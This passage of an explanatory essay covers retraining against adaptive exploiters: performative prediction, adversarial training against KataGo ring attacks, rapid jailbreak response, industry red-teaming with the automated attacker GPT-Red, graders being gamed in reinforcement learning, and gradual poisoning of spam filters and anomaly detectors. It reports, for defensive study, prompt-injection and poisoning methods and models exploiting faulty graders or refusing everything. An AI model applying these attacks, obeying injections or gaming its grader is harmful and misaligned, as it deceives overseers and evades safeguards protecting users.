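None of this measures gaming alone. Harmless apps also change as Android and its programming tools change, so a detector trained on old apps would lose accuracy even if malware authors never tried to evade it.

### When repeated retraining settles

Even if outcomes arrived immediately, retraining might never end, because each new version changes how people behave. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out conditions under which retraining ends. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a default and therefore charges a high interest rate makes the default more likely.

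Consider an online marketplace that publishes a benchmark for its sellers' scores and resets it every month to the latest average. Without a benchmark sellers would average 10, and for every point on the benchmark they pad their scores by half a point:

average score = 10 + 0.5θ

Here θ is the benchmark. When the benchmark is 0, the average is 10, so the marketplace resets the benchmark to 10. Sellers respond with an average of 15, and after the next two resets the average is 17.5 and then 18.75. Each reset halves the benchmark's distance to 20, where the average equals the benchmark and further resets change nothing. If sellers instead pad by 1.2 points for every point on the benchmark, the benchmark rises from 10 to 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and keeps rising.

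Perdomo and colleagues generalise this to models with many parameters, such as the weights in a credit score, where θ stands for all of them. The distribution map D(θ) gives the data that result when the owner uses the model θ. Its sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly people react. If the parameters change by some distance, the data move by at most ε times that distance. The movement of the data is the average distance cases would have to travel to turn the old dataset into the new one. In the marketplace ε is 0.5, because each point on the benchmark moves every score by half a point.

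A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so that refitting returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the data that *that* model would produce. Writing Loss(θ, D) for the average error of model θ on data D:

- a stable model θₛ minimises Loss(θ, D(θₛ)), with the data held fixed
- an optimal model minimises Loss(θ, D(θ)), with the data changing along with the model

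The main theorem is that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

γ and β describe how the slope of the loss changes. Fitting a model means adjusting its parameters to lower the loss until that slope is zero. β is the most the slope can change when the data or the parameters move by one unit. γ is the least the slope grows for each unit the parameters move away from the best fit, so a large γ means the loss curves sharply around a well-defined minimum.

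In the proof, changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because that slope grows by at least γ per unit of change in the model, the new best fit lies at most εβ/γ units from the old one. If that ratio is below 1, every refit moves the model less than the previous one did, and after k refits the remaining distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the original distance. With a ratio of 0.5, ten refits remove more than 99.9% of the distance. With a ratio of 0.95, the bound still allows 60% of it to remain after ten refits. In the marketplace, if the loss is squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1, which padding of 0.5 satisfies but padding of 1.2 doesn't.

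Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any of the theorem's assumptions is dropped, though it can still converge in some cases. They simulated a lender using records of 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, in which applicants could change three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Full retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and never converged when they reacted strongly. A variant in which the lender adjusted the model only slightly each round also converged under weak reactions, even though none of the tested settings met that variant's convergence condition.

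Retraining can also swing back and forth. If sellers lowered their scores by 1.2 points for each point on the benchmark, the benchmark would go from 10 to −2 to 12.4, and the swings would keep widening. A spam filter could do something similar if spammers drop a phrase once the filter blocks it, then return to it after the filter has been refitted on mail without the phrase. Keeping old data can help. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. In the seller example, averaging the last two rounds would make the benchmark settle near 4.5, but averaging would not stop the benchmark that climbs without limit.

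Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare releasing a model after every small update with collecting more data between releases. Frequent releases work well when people react weakly to the model, but retraining settles faster with more data between releases when people react strongly.

The condition is hard to apply to a working system. The loss of a neural network generally has many valleys, so there is no single γ to put into the formula. Nobody knows ε for most populations either. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, know of no dataset built by deploying different models and recording how the real data changed. The Kenyan phone experiment came close, since it measured how far people shift each behaviour when it pays.

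The theory has a more serious problem when applied to exploiters: it treats the distribution map as fixed, so the same model always produces the same data. A spammer who invents a new trick changes the map, which makes a previously stable filter unstable. The theory therefore suits borrowers with a few familiar ways to raise a score better than it suits professional attackers. Later extensions relax some assumptions, for instance by letting people adapt gradually. In *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of sensitivity threshold for models that many organisations train together without pooling their data.

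### A stable rule can still be a bad one

The marketplace settles at a benchmark of 20, which then predicts the average score perfectly. But half of that average is padding, which sellers have to produce every month and which gives buyers no information. The loss measures only prediction error, so the data would give the marketplace no reason to change the benchmark. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

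A stable model may not even have the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and the same arithmetic applies to an exaggerated version of the bank example. Suppose that 70% of risky borrowers and 30% of safe ones default if the bank treats everyone alike. A prediction above 50% raises a borrower's risk, through the interest rate, by a fifth of the difference between the prediction and 50%, and a prediction below 50% lowers it in the same way. The stable model predicts 75% for risky borrowers and 25% for safe ones, and exactly those shares default. Its average squared error is 0.1875, all of it due to chance.

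The bank can lower its error by exaggerating. If it predicts 83% and 17%, about 77% of risky borrowers and 23% of safe ones default. The predictions are now wrong on average, but the outcomes are easier to predict, so the error falls to 0.1833. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. The exaggerated predictions are optimal in the theory's sense, but they push more risky borrowers into default. So neither stability nor optimality makes a rule good for the people it is used on, unless the loss includes what happens to them.

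### Who adapts to whom

In the standard model of strategic classification, the owner commits to a rule and everyone else responds. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that who in effect moves first depends on how fast each side adapts relative to the other. In their example, a company retrains its spam filter every couple of hours while spammers change their emails once a week. A spammer gains little by beating the current filter, because it will change within hours, and does better to choose the email that will fare best after the filter has adapted to it. This makes the slower side the leader and the faster side the follower.

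People do plan around fast algorithms in this way. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-hailing drivers who logged off together so that the pricing software would register a shortage and raise fares, then logged back on.

A model's owner can do better by responding to gaming than by committing to a model first. Suppose a model predicts an outcome from one feature whose correct weight is 1, and everyone can pad the feature by up to 2 units. If the owner sets the weight first, everyone pads by the full 2 units, so the owner's best weight is 0.2, and each person's score rises by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If people move first and the owner then refits, the weight drops to 1/(1 + padding²). Padding by 2 still gains 0.4, but padding by 1 leaves the weight at 0.5 and gains 0.5, so people pad less, which also cuts the owner's loss due to padding from 0.40 to 0.25.

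This example unrealistically assumes a model with no constant term. A model with one could subtract the same padding from everybody. But Zrnic and colleagues also proved that in logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no decisions, both sides do at least as well when people lead, provided that only the undeserving pad. In simulations, the benefit disappeared when people could pad only a little or when most people were deserving.

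They also note that, for losses in general, either side may prefer to move first or to move second, so updating faster in order to move second is not always better. When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, moving second is never worse. Spam filtering is fairly close to this case, so there is good reason to update a spam filter quickly. A lender also wants deserving applicants to succeed, and the lender with the pass mark of 650 would have let gamers in if it had refitted.

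Speed here means how quickly each side reacts to the other. Fraudsters who change tactics every week are faster than a bank that refits its fraud model every night on outcomes that are 90 days old. Exploiters can also choose their own pace, whereas Zrnic and colleagues assume this pace is fixed.

### Retraining compared with designing for manipulation

The alternative to constant retraining is to predict how people will react and build that prediction into the rule, as the Kenyan researchers did. Such a rule can work from its first day, before anyone has gamed it. But the owner first has to find out how easily people can change each feature, whereas retraining requires only recent outcomes.

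In performative prediction, retraining moves toward a stable model, while advance design is meant to find an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the two models can differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when a case moves by one unit. When people barely react, ε is small, and retraining ends up close to the optimum without anyone studying their behaviour. When they react strongly, the gap can be large and retraining may not settle, so advance design is most valuable in these cases. It is also riskier, because a wrong estimate of people's reactions does more damage. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that an owner can use current data to check whether a model is stable, but would need to know what data every other model would produce to confirm that it is optimal.

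Owners can choose features that are hard for exploiters to change and still retrain regularly. Deniz and colleagues' malicious-domain detector examines where a domain is hosted instead of what its pages contain. A new domain name is cheap, but attackers tend to reuse their hosting. More than 80% of the internet addresses that hosted malicious domains on a given day had also hosted them in the previous week. The detector still needs fresh data every two weeks.

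Some malware researchers train detectors to rely on patterns that have held across several years. *TIF* (2025) reports that this improved a measure of performance over time by up to 8% in the first year after training, though the advantage shrank in later years. The detector performed nearly as well as one retrained every month, without new labelled apps.

*Moirae* (2026) goes further and uses no malware training data. It runs each app and has AI agents judge what the app does. On apps from 2017 to 2021, its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%, while the accuracy of a conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% to 62%. The comparison may overstate the agents' advantage, since the AI models behind them probably learned from text written after those apps appeared. Exploiters can also evade this method. It caught only about 77% of the malicious apps from 2021,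 because some do nothing harmful until particular conditions are met, and those conditions may never arise during the test.

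## Defences that are trained again on each new attack

Ordinary retraining uses attacks that exploiters have already carried out. In adversarial training, the owner attacks its own model, retrains it on the attacks that work, and repeats the process. This lets the owner find weaknesses before anyone has exploited them, provided its search turns up the ones that exploiters would find.

### How the loop works

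In each round, the owner searches for inputs that make the current model fail, adds them to the training data with the correct responses, and retrains the model. The next search targets the retrained model.

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss on recorded cases. Adversarial training looks for the θ that minimises

average over cases x of [ the largest Loss(θ, x′) that any allowed change from x to x′ can cause ]

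The allowed changes are those an exploiter could make, such as rewording an email. This is the leader-follower game again, with the owner as leader. For a large neural network, nobody can compute exactly the largest loss these changes can cause, so the owner estimates it by searching, and a weak search underestimates it.

Using a fixed list of past attacks makes the owner's estimate of the worst-case loss less accurate, because it covers only the attacks on the list and not everything an attacker could do. The model can score perfectly on the list by learning a feature those attacks happen to share, such as a stock phrase, and an attacker who avoids the phrase gets through. A search for new attacks against the retrained model would soon find some without the phrase, and the next round of training would have to deal with them.

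Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in something the model reads while working for a user, such as a web page or an email. When companies search for such attacks on their own products, they call it red-teaming. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, notes that writing attacks by hand doesn't scale, and that companies and researchers now commonly pair an automated red-teamer with adversarial training.

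In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained a smaller GPT-5-series model separately against three attackers: a language model that wrote attacks but never learned, the same model able to test drafts on the defender, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. On attacks held out from training, the defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust. During that run, the success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist the attacker's current approach, and recovered when the attacker found another.

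### The Go experiments

Go is a cleaner test of these defences than language models are. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it. The rules limit what an attacker can do, every game has a clear winner, and a program doesn't have to become worse at normal play to resist attacks. The best programs are also far stronger than any human, so a general lack of skill can't explain their failures.

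In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They trained an attacking program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it won 97% of the time, although it loses to amateurs. The attacking program gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring. This works because KataGo misjudges whether ring-shaped groups are safe. A novice can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation.

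KataGo's developer began retraining it against the trap in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of the games KataGo played against itself started from hand-written positions with such rings, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players reported new variants. KataGo gradually became immune to the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, using the equivalent of about 1,155 days on one V100 graphics chip. After this training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against that version.

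Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The first defence was the full loop of attack and retraining, repeated for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the newest attacker and the rest against itself. The second defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings. The researchers therefore trained a professional-level Go program that uses a vision transformer, which doesn't have that restriction.

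All three defences failed against new attackers. In the table, "search" is the number of visits, which is roughly how many positions the defending program examines before each move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level with 64 visits.

| Defended program | New attacker | Search | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
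| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | ring attack, continued from round nine | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | ring attack, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, the attacker gets KataGo to give away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. The May 2024 version had already trained on positions from this attack and from the ring attack in the first row.

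The nine-round experiment shows the problem most clearly. In every round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time, and the final version beat all the attackers it had trained against, so a test using only those attackers would have suggested that it was secure. Yet the separately trained attacker, which had no access to the intermediate versions, beat it with another ring. The new rings differed from the old ones in size, position and the stones inside them, which hardly matters to a human player. KataGo therefore seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule that novices can learn from an explanation.

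The vision transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training process instead. A program that only plays copies of itself may never meet an opponent that builds rings on purpose, and so never have to learn to assess them.

The defences did make attacks less reliable and increase the computation they required. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games when the defended program searched 512 positions but only 4% when it searched 4,096, and the attacker stopped improving after about 1,400 chip-days of training. The original attacker, by contrast, had adapted quickly from weak to strong settings of the undefended KataGo. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could make exploiting KataGo require too much computation to be practical.

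So far, attackers have needed less computing than defenders. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the computing that went into the defended program, and the round-nine attacker used 26%. The defended program's totals include KataGo's original training, which its developer would have done anyway. Within the nine-round loop, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as retraining KataGo to resist them. Resisting a known attack therefore takes comparatively little computing. Most of the owner's computing goes into searching for unknown attacks, and the owner has to find nearly all of them because an attacker needs only one that works.

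### Rapid response to new jailbreaks

If a system's owner can't find every attack in advance but can easily block known ones, it makes sense to focus on blocking new attacks quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues tested this idea on language models in *Rapid Response* (2024), at a time when attackers were publicly breaking new defences within hours of release.

One study used a language model as a filter that checks each prompt before the main model answers. The filter's owner sees one successful example of a new jailbreak technique. Another language model then writes up to 1,000 variants that use the same technique to ask for different harmful things. The owner retrains the filter on these variants, mixed with ordinary harmless prompts so that it doesn't learn to block everything.

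The researchers tried this on six techniques and three main models. After retraining on one example of each technique, the filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and of altered versions that the owner had never seen by 93.6%. It refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

Much of the gain came from the variants. Across both groups of attacks, the success rate was 12% when the filter trained on copies of the single example and about 1.3% when it trained on 1,000 variants. Using a stronger model to write the variants also helped, though less. Peng and colleagues also tried a defence that needed less computing, in which a language model wrote text patterns to match the known attacks. It did well on further attacks of the same kind but much worse on altered ones.

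The results depend on the owner noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that a slower check, run after the model has answered, would catch it. They acknowledge that rapid response may not be enough by itself if a single answer can do serious harm. They also chose the altered attacks in advance. Real attackers would study the retrained filter before choosing theirs, and *The Attacker Moves Second* found that this makes a large difference.

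### Continuous red-teaming at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

By 2026 the large AI companies were both searching for attacks themselves and responding quickly to attacks that others found. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how Google does this for Gmail, Docs and its other office software. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated tools, outside researchers whom it pays for reports, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack, check for duplicates and add it to a catalogue. Software then generates variants, and Google trains its filters on some variants and tests them on the rest. Because retraining takes time, engineers can first block a specific pattern by changing a setting. Gavish writes that attacks on the Gemini model now succeed less often, but gives no success rates.

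OpenAI announced in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that it was using an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its browser agent, which clicks and types on a user's behalf. According to ITPro, OpenAI feeds successful attacks back into training and prioritises those that currently work, a process it calls a "rapid response loop". OpenAI conceded in the same post that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported.

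GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, is a much larger version of such an attacker. In each training exercise, it can change one thing that an outsider could plausibly control, such as a search result. It tests drafts of its attack on the defending model and submits the best one. It earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage (training by trial and reward) of a recent commercial model.

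Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker had to train against several defenders, each with different weaknesses, to learn to look for the particular weaknesses of the model it faced. Against a single defender, it tended to settle on a narrow range of attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a blog post about the same work, reports that the resulting attacker, GPT-Red, found a working attack on an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of scenarios from a public red-teaming competition, compared with 13% for human testers. The attacker also practised on a simulation of the AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

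Anthropic, by contrast, has written that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. Both claims may be true, because OpenAI's comparison fixed the scenarios and goals beforehand. Wallace and colleagues note that humans may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. A company that replaced its human testers with GPT-Red could therefore get better at blocking familiar kinds of attack while missing new ones.

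OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and how robust that model looks depends heavily on the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the chat itself | 0.05% succeed |
| GPT-Red attacking new scenarios, with repeated tries | under 4% succeed |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | none succeed |
| Strongest attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | model resists between just over 50% and 89% |

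The last row is the hardest test, because the researchers trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half, and also left out whole areas such as programming tasks. Some of the apparent failures in that row come from ambiguous cases and grading errors, so no model could score 100%. Even so, failure rates range from zero to nearly one in two, which makes a single headline figure uninformative.

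The Go experiments suggest an even harder test, which is to train a new GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6 and measure how often it wins. The under-4% figure comes from a GPT-Red that had trained against models up to GPT-5.5 and could try out attacks on GPT-5.6 but not train against it. In Go, the old attackers also did badly against the retrained program, but attackers trained against its final version succeeded. OpenAI plans to keep training stronger attackers, which would provide this test for each new model.

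OpenAI also searches for jailbreaks that each work on many harmful requests. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an A100 graphics chip for this search. It says it will keep searching while the model is in use, and will reproduce, mitigate and retest any jailbreak that people report.

Anthropic's figures have also improved, though unevenly. VentureBeat reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8's browser agent without additional safeguards, and that the model did worse than its predecessor against attacks in coding tasks. For the later Opus 5, the attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios was zero, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The two figures may not be comparable, since the later one may include the safeguards. In a more direct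 comparison by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

A low attack success rate gives less protection when attackers can keep trying. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions a 1% attack success rate in an earlier Anthropic test and describes it as a meaningful risk. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.05%, reaching the same probability would take about 2,000 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attack that fails once will often fail again, but an attacker who learns from failures may do better than these figures suggest.

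### Forgetting and cycling

A model retrained only on new attacks may lose its resistance to old ones, which researchers call forgetting. Attackers and defenders can then repeat earlier moves in a cycle, as when spammers return to a phrase that the retrained filter no longer blocks. In such a cycle, each retraining improves the model's resistance to the latest attack but not its resistance overall.

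*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Core War, a 1984 programming game. Players write short programs that run in the same simulated memory, each designed to crash the others and keep running. Programs can overwrite one another's code, so small changes can reverse the result of a battle.

The researchers had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write programs and repeatedly modify them, keeping the ones that fought best. They first evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones. But the average evolved program beat or tied with only 27.9%, so most did poorly against opponents other than the one they had evolved to fight.

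They then ran the process in rounds, adding the winner of each round to the list of opponents that the next program had to do well against. In one version, a new program faced only the previous winner, while in another it faced up to ten of its predecessors. The researchers then looked for cycles, groups of three programs in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Using up to ten predecessors instead of one reduced the number of cycles by 77%.

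Programs from later rounds also did better against human-written programs they had never faced. This happened with short histories too, so training against a series of different opponents helps even if the program faces each one only briefly. The longer history mainly helped prevent cycling.

The obvious remedy for forgetting is to keep old attacks in the training data. In the Go experiment, KataGo's training data included games from all earlier rounds, and each version generally beat every earlier attacker. The attackers' training data covered only recent games, yet later attackers still generally beat earlier versions of KataGo, presumably because all those versions had much the same weakness. Dropping old data therefore doesn't always cause forgetting, but an owner can't count on that, and storing old attacks is cheap.

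A model trained on a long history of opponents may also be slow to learn a new attack that exploiters are using today. With ten past opponents, the newest gets only a tenth of the training, and with a hundred it gets a hundredth. An owner can offset this by giving the newest attack extra weight for a while.

Keeping a history of past attacks doesn't protect a system against attacks that aren't in it. KataGo kept its old games through all nine rounds of retraining and still lost to a new kind of ring. Core War's programs became more general partly because their opponents varied widely, whereas nearly all the Go attackers used rings.

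### When the model in training games its grader

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is another exploiter. The model tries a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader, which may be a short program or another language model, is a decision rule whose score is a proxy for what the developers want. Over many attempts, training will find and reinforce behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that exploits a mistake in the grader, even if the model has no intention to cheat.

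In one exercise from GPT-Red's training, the defending model had instructions never to use emojis or special symbols, and a short program checked its replies. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The program counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols, so the attacker got credit for a successful attack even though no reasonable person would object to what the defender did. Wallace and colleagues report that their attacking models commonly exploited such ambiguous cases.

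The developers closed several loopholes of this kind. An attacker could cheat by editing parts of the exercise that no outsider could reach, so automatic checks now reject such attacks and give them a reward of zero. In the jailbreak exercises, an attacker could score well by including the harmful material in its own prompt and asking for a translation, without the defender revealing anything new. The developers added a filter to reject those prompts, and another to reject conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

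The defending model can also game its reward. If it earned points only for resisting attacks, it could score highly by refusing every task. This is why it also has to complete the user's original task, and why OpenAI separately checked that GPT-5.6 had not started refusing legitimate requests.

Developers have an advantage over the owner of a spam filter here, because they can read every attempt the model made and stop the training at any point. But exploiting a loophole raises the score they are watching, so a run that has gone wrong can look successful. If GPT-Red wins by exploiting the grader, the defender learns to satisfy a faulty check, and its measured robustness may improve even though it is no harder to attack. Wallace and colleagues judged their checks highly effective, but they based this on reading examples, which could miss a rare loophole.

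## How exploiters manipulate the learning itself

When an owner retrains a model every Monday by the same method on the previous week's data, the model changes but the retraining procedure stays fixed. An exploiter who knows that procedure can choose today's behaviour for its effect on next week's model, and may accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

### Poisoning a training set

Poisoning means feeding a learning system data chosen to push its future decisions the way the attacker wants. Attackers usually can't access a company's existing training data, but *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that they can often add to it. For example, security companies collect malware samples from public websites and decoy computers, and an attacker can leave crafted samples in both.

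The attacker first works out which data the owner collects and how those data are labeled, then supplies cases that look ordinary enough for the owner to keep. These cases have no effect until the owner retrains the model on them, after which it makes the mistakes the attacker planned.

Some attackers try to create a blind spot for a later attack, while others try to make the system reject legitimate cases until its owner switches it off. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) demonstrates the second kind of attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores each word based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends emails that contain an entire dictionary. The user correctly marks them as spam, and the filter learns to treat thousands of ordinary words as signs of spam.

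The attack takes surprisingly few messages. In Nelson's experiments, 101 attack emails, 1% of the training set, made the filter unusable. Suppose a mailbox holds 5,000 honest emails and 5,000 spam emails, and the word "invoice" appears in 20 of the honest ones and 5 of the spam, giving it a spam score of about 20%. After the filter learns 101 dictionary emails as spam, the word appears in 106 of 5,101 spam emails, and its score rises to about 84%. The same happens to every other uncommon word, and honest emails contain many of them.

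An attacker can also target a single email. A company that wants a rival's bid to end up in the customer's spam folder could send the customer junk containing words the bid is likely to use. The company has to guess some of those words, but the rest of the customer's mail arrives normally, so the customer has less reason to notice the attack.

In one defence, which Nelson calls "reject on negative impact", the owner trains the filter with and without a new message, compares the two versions on reference emails whose labels are certain, and discards the message if it makes the filter worse. A dictionary email should fail this test because it damages the scores of many words. An attack on one bid might pass, since the reference emails may contain nothing like that bid.

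### Moving a detector a little at a time

Many security systems have no labelled examples of attacks. They learn what is normal and raise an alarm when something deviates too far from it. Because normal behaviour changes, they have to keep learning, and an attacker can use this to shift what they classify as normal.

Suppose a detector tracks how much data a server sends each day. It keeps a running average, which starts at 100, and raises an alarm if a day's reading is more than 20 above it. Otherwise it updates:

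new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × today's reading

An intruder wants to send 200 in one day, which would set off the alarm. Instead, the intruder brings each day's total to exactly 20 above the average, which is never enough to trigger it. The first reading is 120, which moves the average from 100 to 102. The next is 122, which moves it to 104. The average keeps rising by 2 a day and reaches 180 after 40 days, so a reading of 200 no longer sets off the alarm.

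The intruder can't raise the average nearly as far without controlling every reading. If every second reading is an honest 100, those readings pull the average down, and it stops rising at 120. To get 200 accepted, the intruder must supply more than about four-fifths of the readings. Owners can protect a detector by limiting how much any one source contributes. For an online service, this limit is weak if the intruder can easily open more accounts.

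The theoretical results in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* support this. The paper studies detectors that compare new data with an average of past data, and finds that poisoning works well when nothing constrains the attacker. But poisoning can become arbitrarily difficult if the attacker controls only part of the traffic, or if the owner sets a limit on false alarms. The limit helps because once the average has moved far enough, honest data no longer fits it and triggers false alarms. If the detector above also reacted to unusually low readings, every honest 100 would set it off once the average passed 120, and somebody would probably investigate.

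### The boiling frog experiments

In *ANTIDOTE* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tried gradual poisoning on a more realistic detector. It monitors traffic on an internet provider's main links for floods of data meant to knock a victim offline. It uses a week of measurements to learn the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic, then raises an alarm when those patterns leave too much of a new measurement unexplained.

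The attacker first sends uneven bursts of junk traffic along the route the flood will take. This makes traffic on that route vary a lot, so the detector learns the variation as a normal pattern. When the flood comes, that pattern accounts for most of it, leaving little to trigger the alarm.

The researchers used traffic records from Abilene, an American research network. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. After an attacker spent one week adding junk that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the detector missed 28%. This attacker could see only the traffic entering the network at one point, and added more junk when that traffic was already heavy. An unrealistic, all-knowing attacker raised the miss rate to 38%. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), an earlier summary of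 this work, reported that letting the detector learn more patterns gave no useful protection.

A "boiling frog" attack, named after the folk tale, poisons a detector gradually. The owner retrains the detector every week and discards any measurements that set off an alarm, while the attacker starts with a little junk traffic and increases it weekly. When traffic on the poisoned links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half of all floods after three weeks, and at 15% a week it missed more than 70%. To make the detector miss half of all floods after a single week, the attacker would have had to raise traffic by roughly 18%.

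Discarding suspicious measurements hardly helped, because the detector that flagged them had itself learned from poisoned data. It rejected only about 5% of the junk under the slower schedules. Under the 15% schedule it rejected more at first, but the rate fell to about 5% after a month.

The one-week results come from real traffic, but the team had to simulate steady traffic for the gradual attack. Real traffic changed so much from week to week that the detector often worked badly even without an attacker. They argue that steady traffic is easier for a detector, which seems right, since ordinary drift can mask slow poisoning. Still, the exact figures of 50% and 70% may not carry over to a working network.

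Their defence, also called ANTIDOTE, reduces the influence of extreme measurements by using medians where the original detector uses averages. If five readings are 10, 11, 9, 10 and 60, the average is 20 but the median is still 10. Nelson reports that the two detectors performed similarly on clean data, and that 10% junk traffic made the original much worse and ANTIDOTE only slightly worse. Anyone who controls less than half of the data can't move ANTIDOTE's measure of spread arbitrarily far. But medians mainly protect against a minority of extreme readings. In the running-average example, the intruder supplies every reading, so a median would rise too.

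Gradual poisoning also threatens factories and utilities. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) describes neural-network detectors that operators retrain on data from the running plant because the signals drift over time. An attacker who controls some sensors can send false signals during retraining, so the detector misses later attacks. The attack worked on both synthetic and real plant data.

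### Playing against a learning algorithm

Poisoning attacks exploit particular detectors. Game theorists have studied more generally how much anyone can gain by knowing how an opponent learns.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, use penalty kicks to explain the problem. Suppose a goalkeeper uses a formula, known to the kicker, to favor whichever side has worked best so far. The kicker may then kick left partly to draw the goalkeeper left next time.

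Designers usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the difference between what the learner earned and what it would have earned by playing the single best action in every round. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round shrinks toward zero as play continues, whatever the opponent does. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) showed in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that this guarantee often doesn't protect the learner from exploitation.

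Their benchmark is the leader-follower value, the most the exploiter could earn per round by committing to a strategy in advance and letting the learner choose its best response. They proved that an exploiter can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner and can sometimes do much better. The table adapts their example, with the exploiter's payoff first and the learner's second.

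| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Exploiter plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader-follower value here is 0. The exploiter would like to play Bottom against Right, but a learner who expects Bottom more than half the time will choose Middle, and the exploiter then loses 2.

Now suppose the learner always plays whichever action would have earned the most so far, and the game lasts 1,000 rounds. The exploiter plays Top for the first 500 rounds, which brings Left's total to 50 and Middle's to −500. It then plays Bottom for the remaining 500. Left loses a point per round and drops to zero after 50 rounds. From then on, the learner plays Right, whose total is zero, because Left's total is negative and Middle's needs the rest of the game to return to zero. The exploiter earns 2 in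 each of the last 450 rounds, or 0.9 per round over the whole game.

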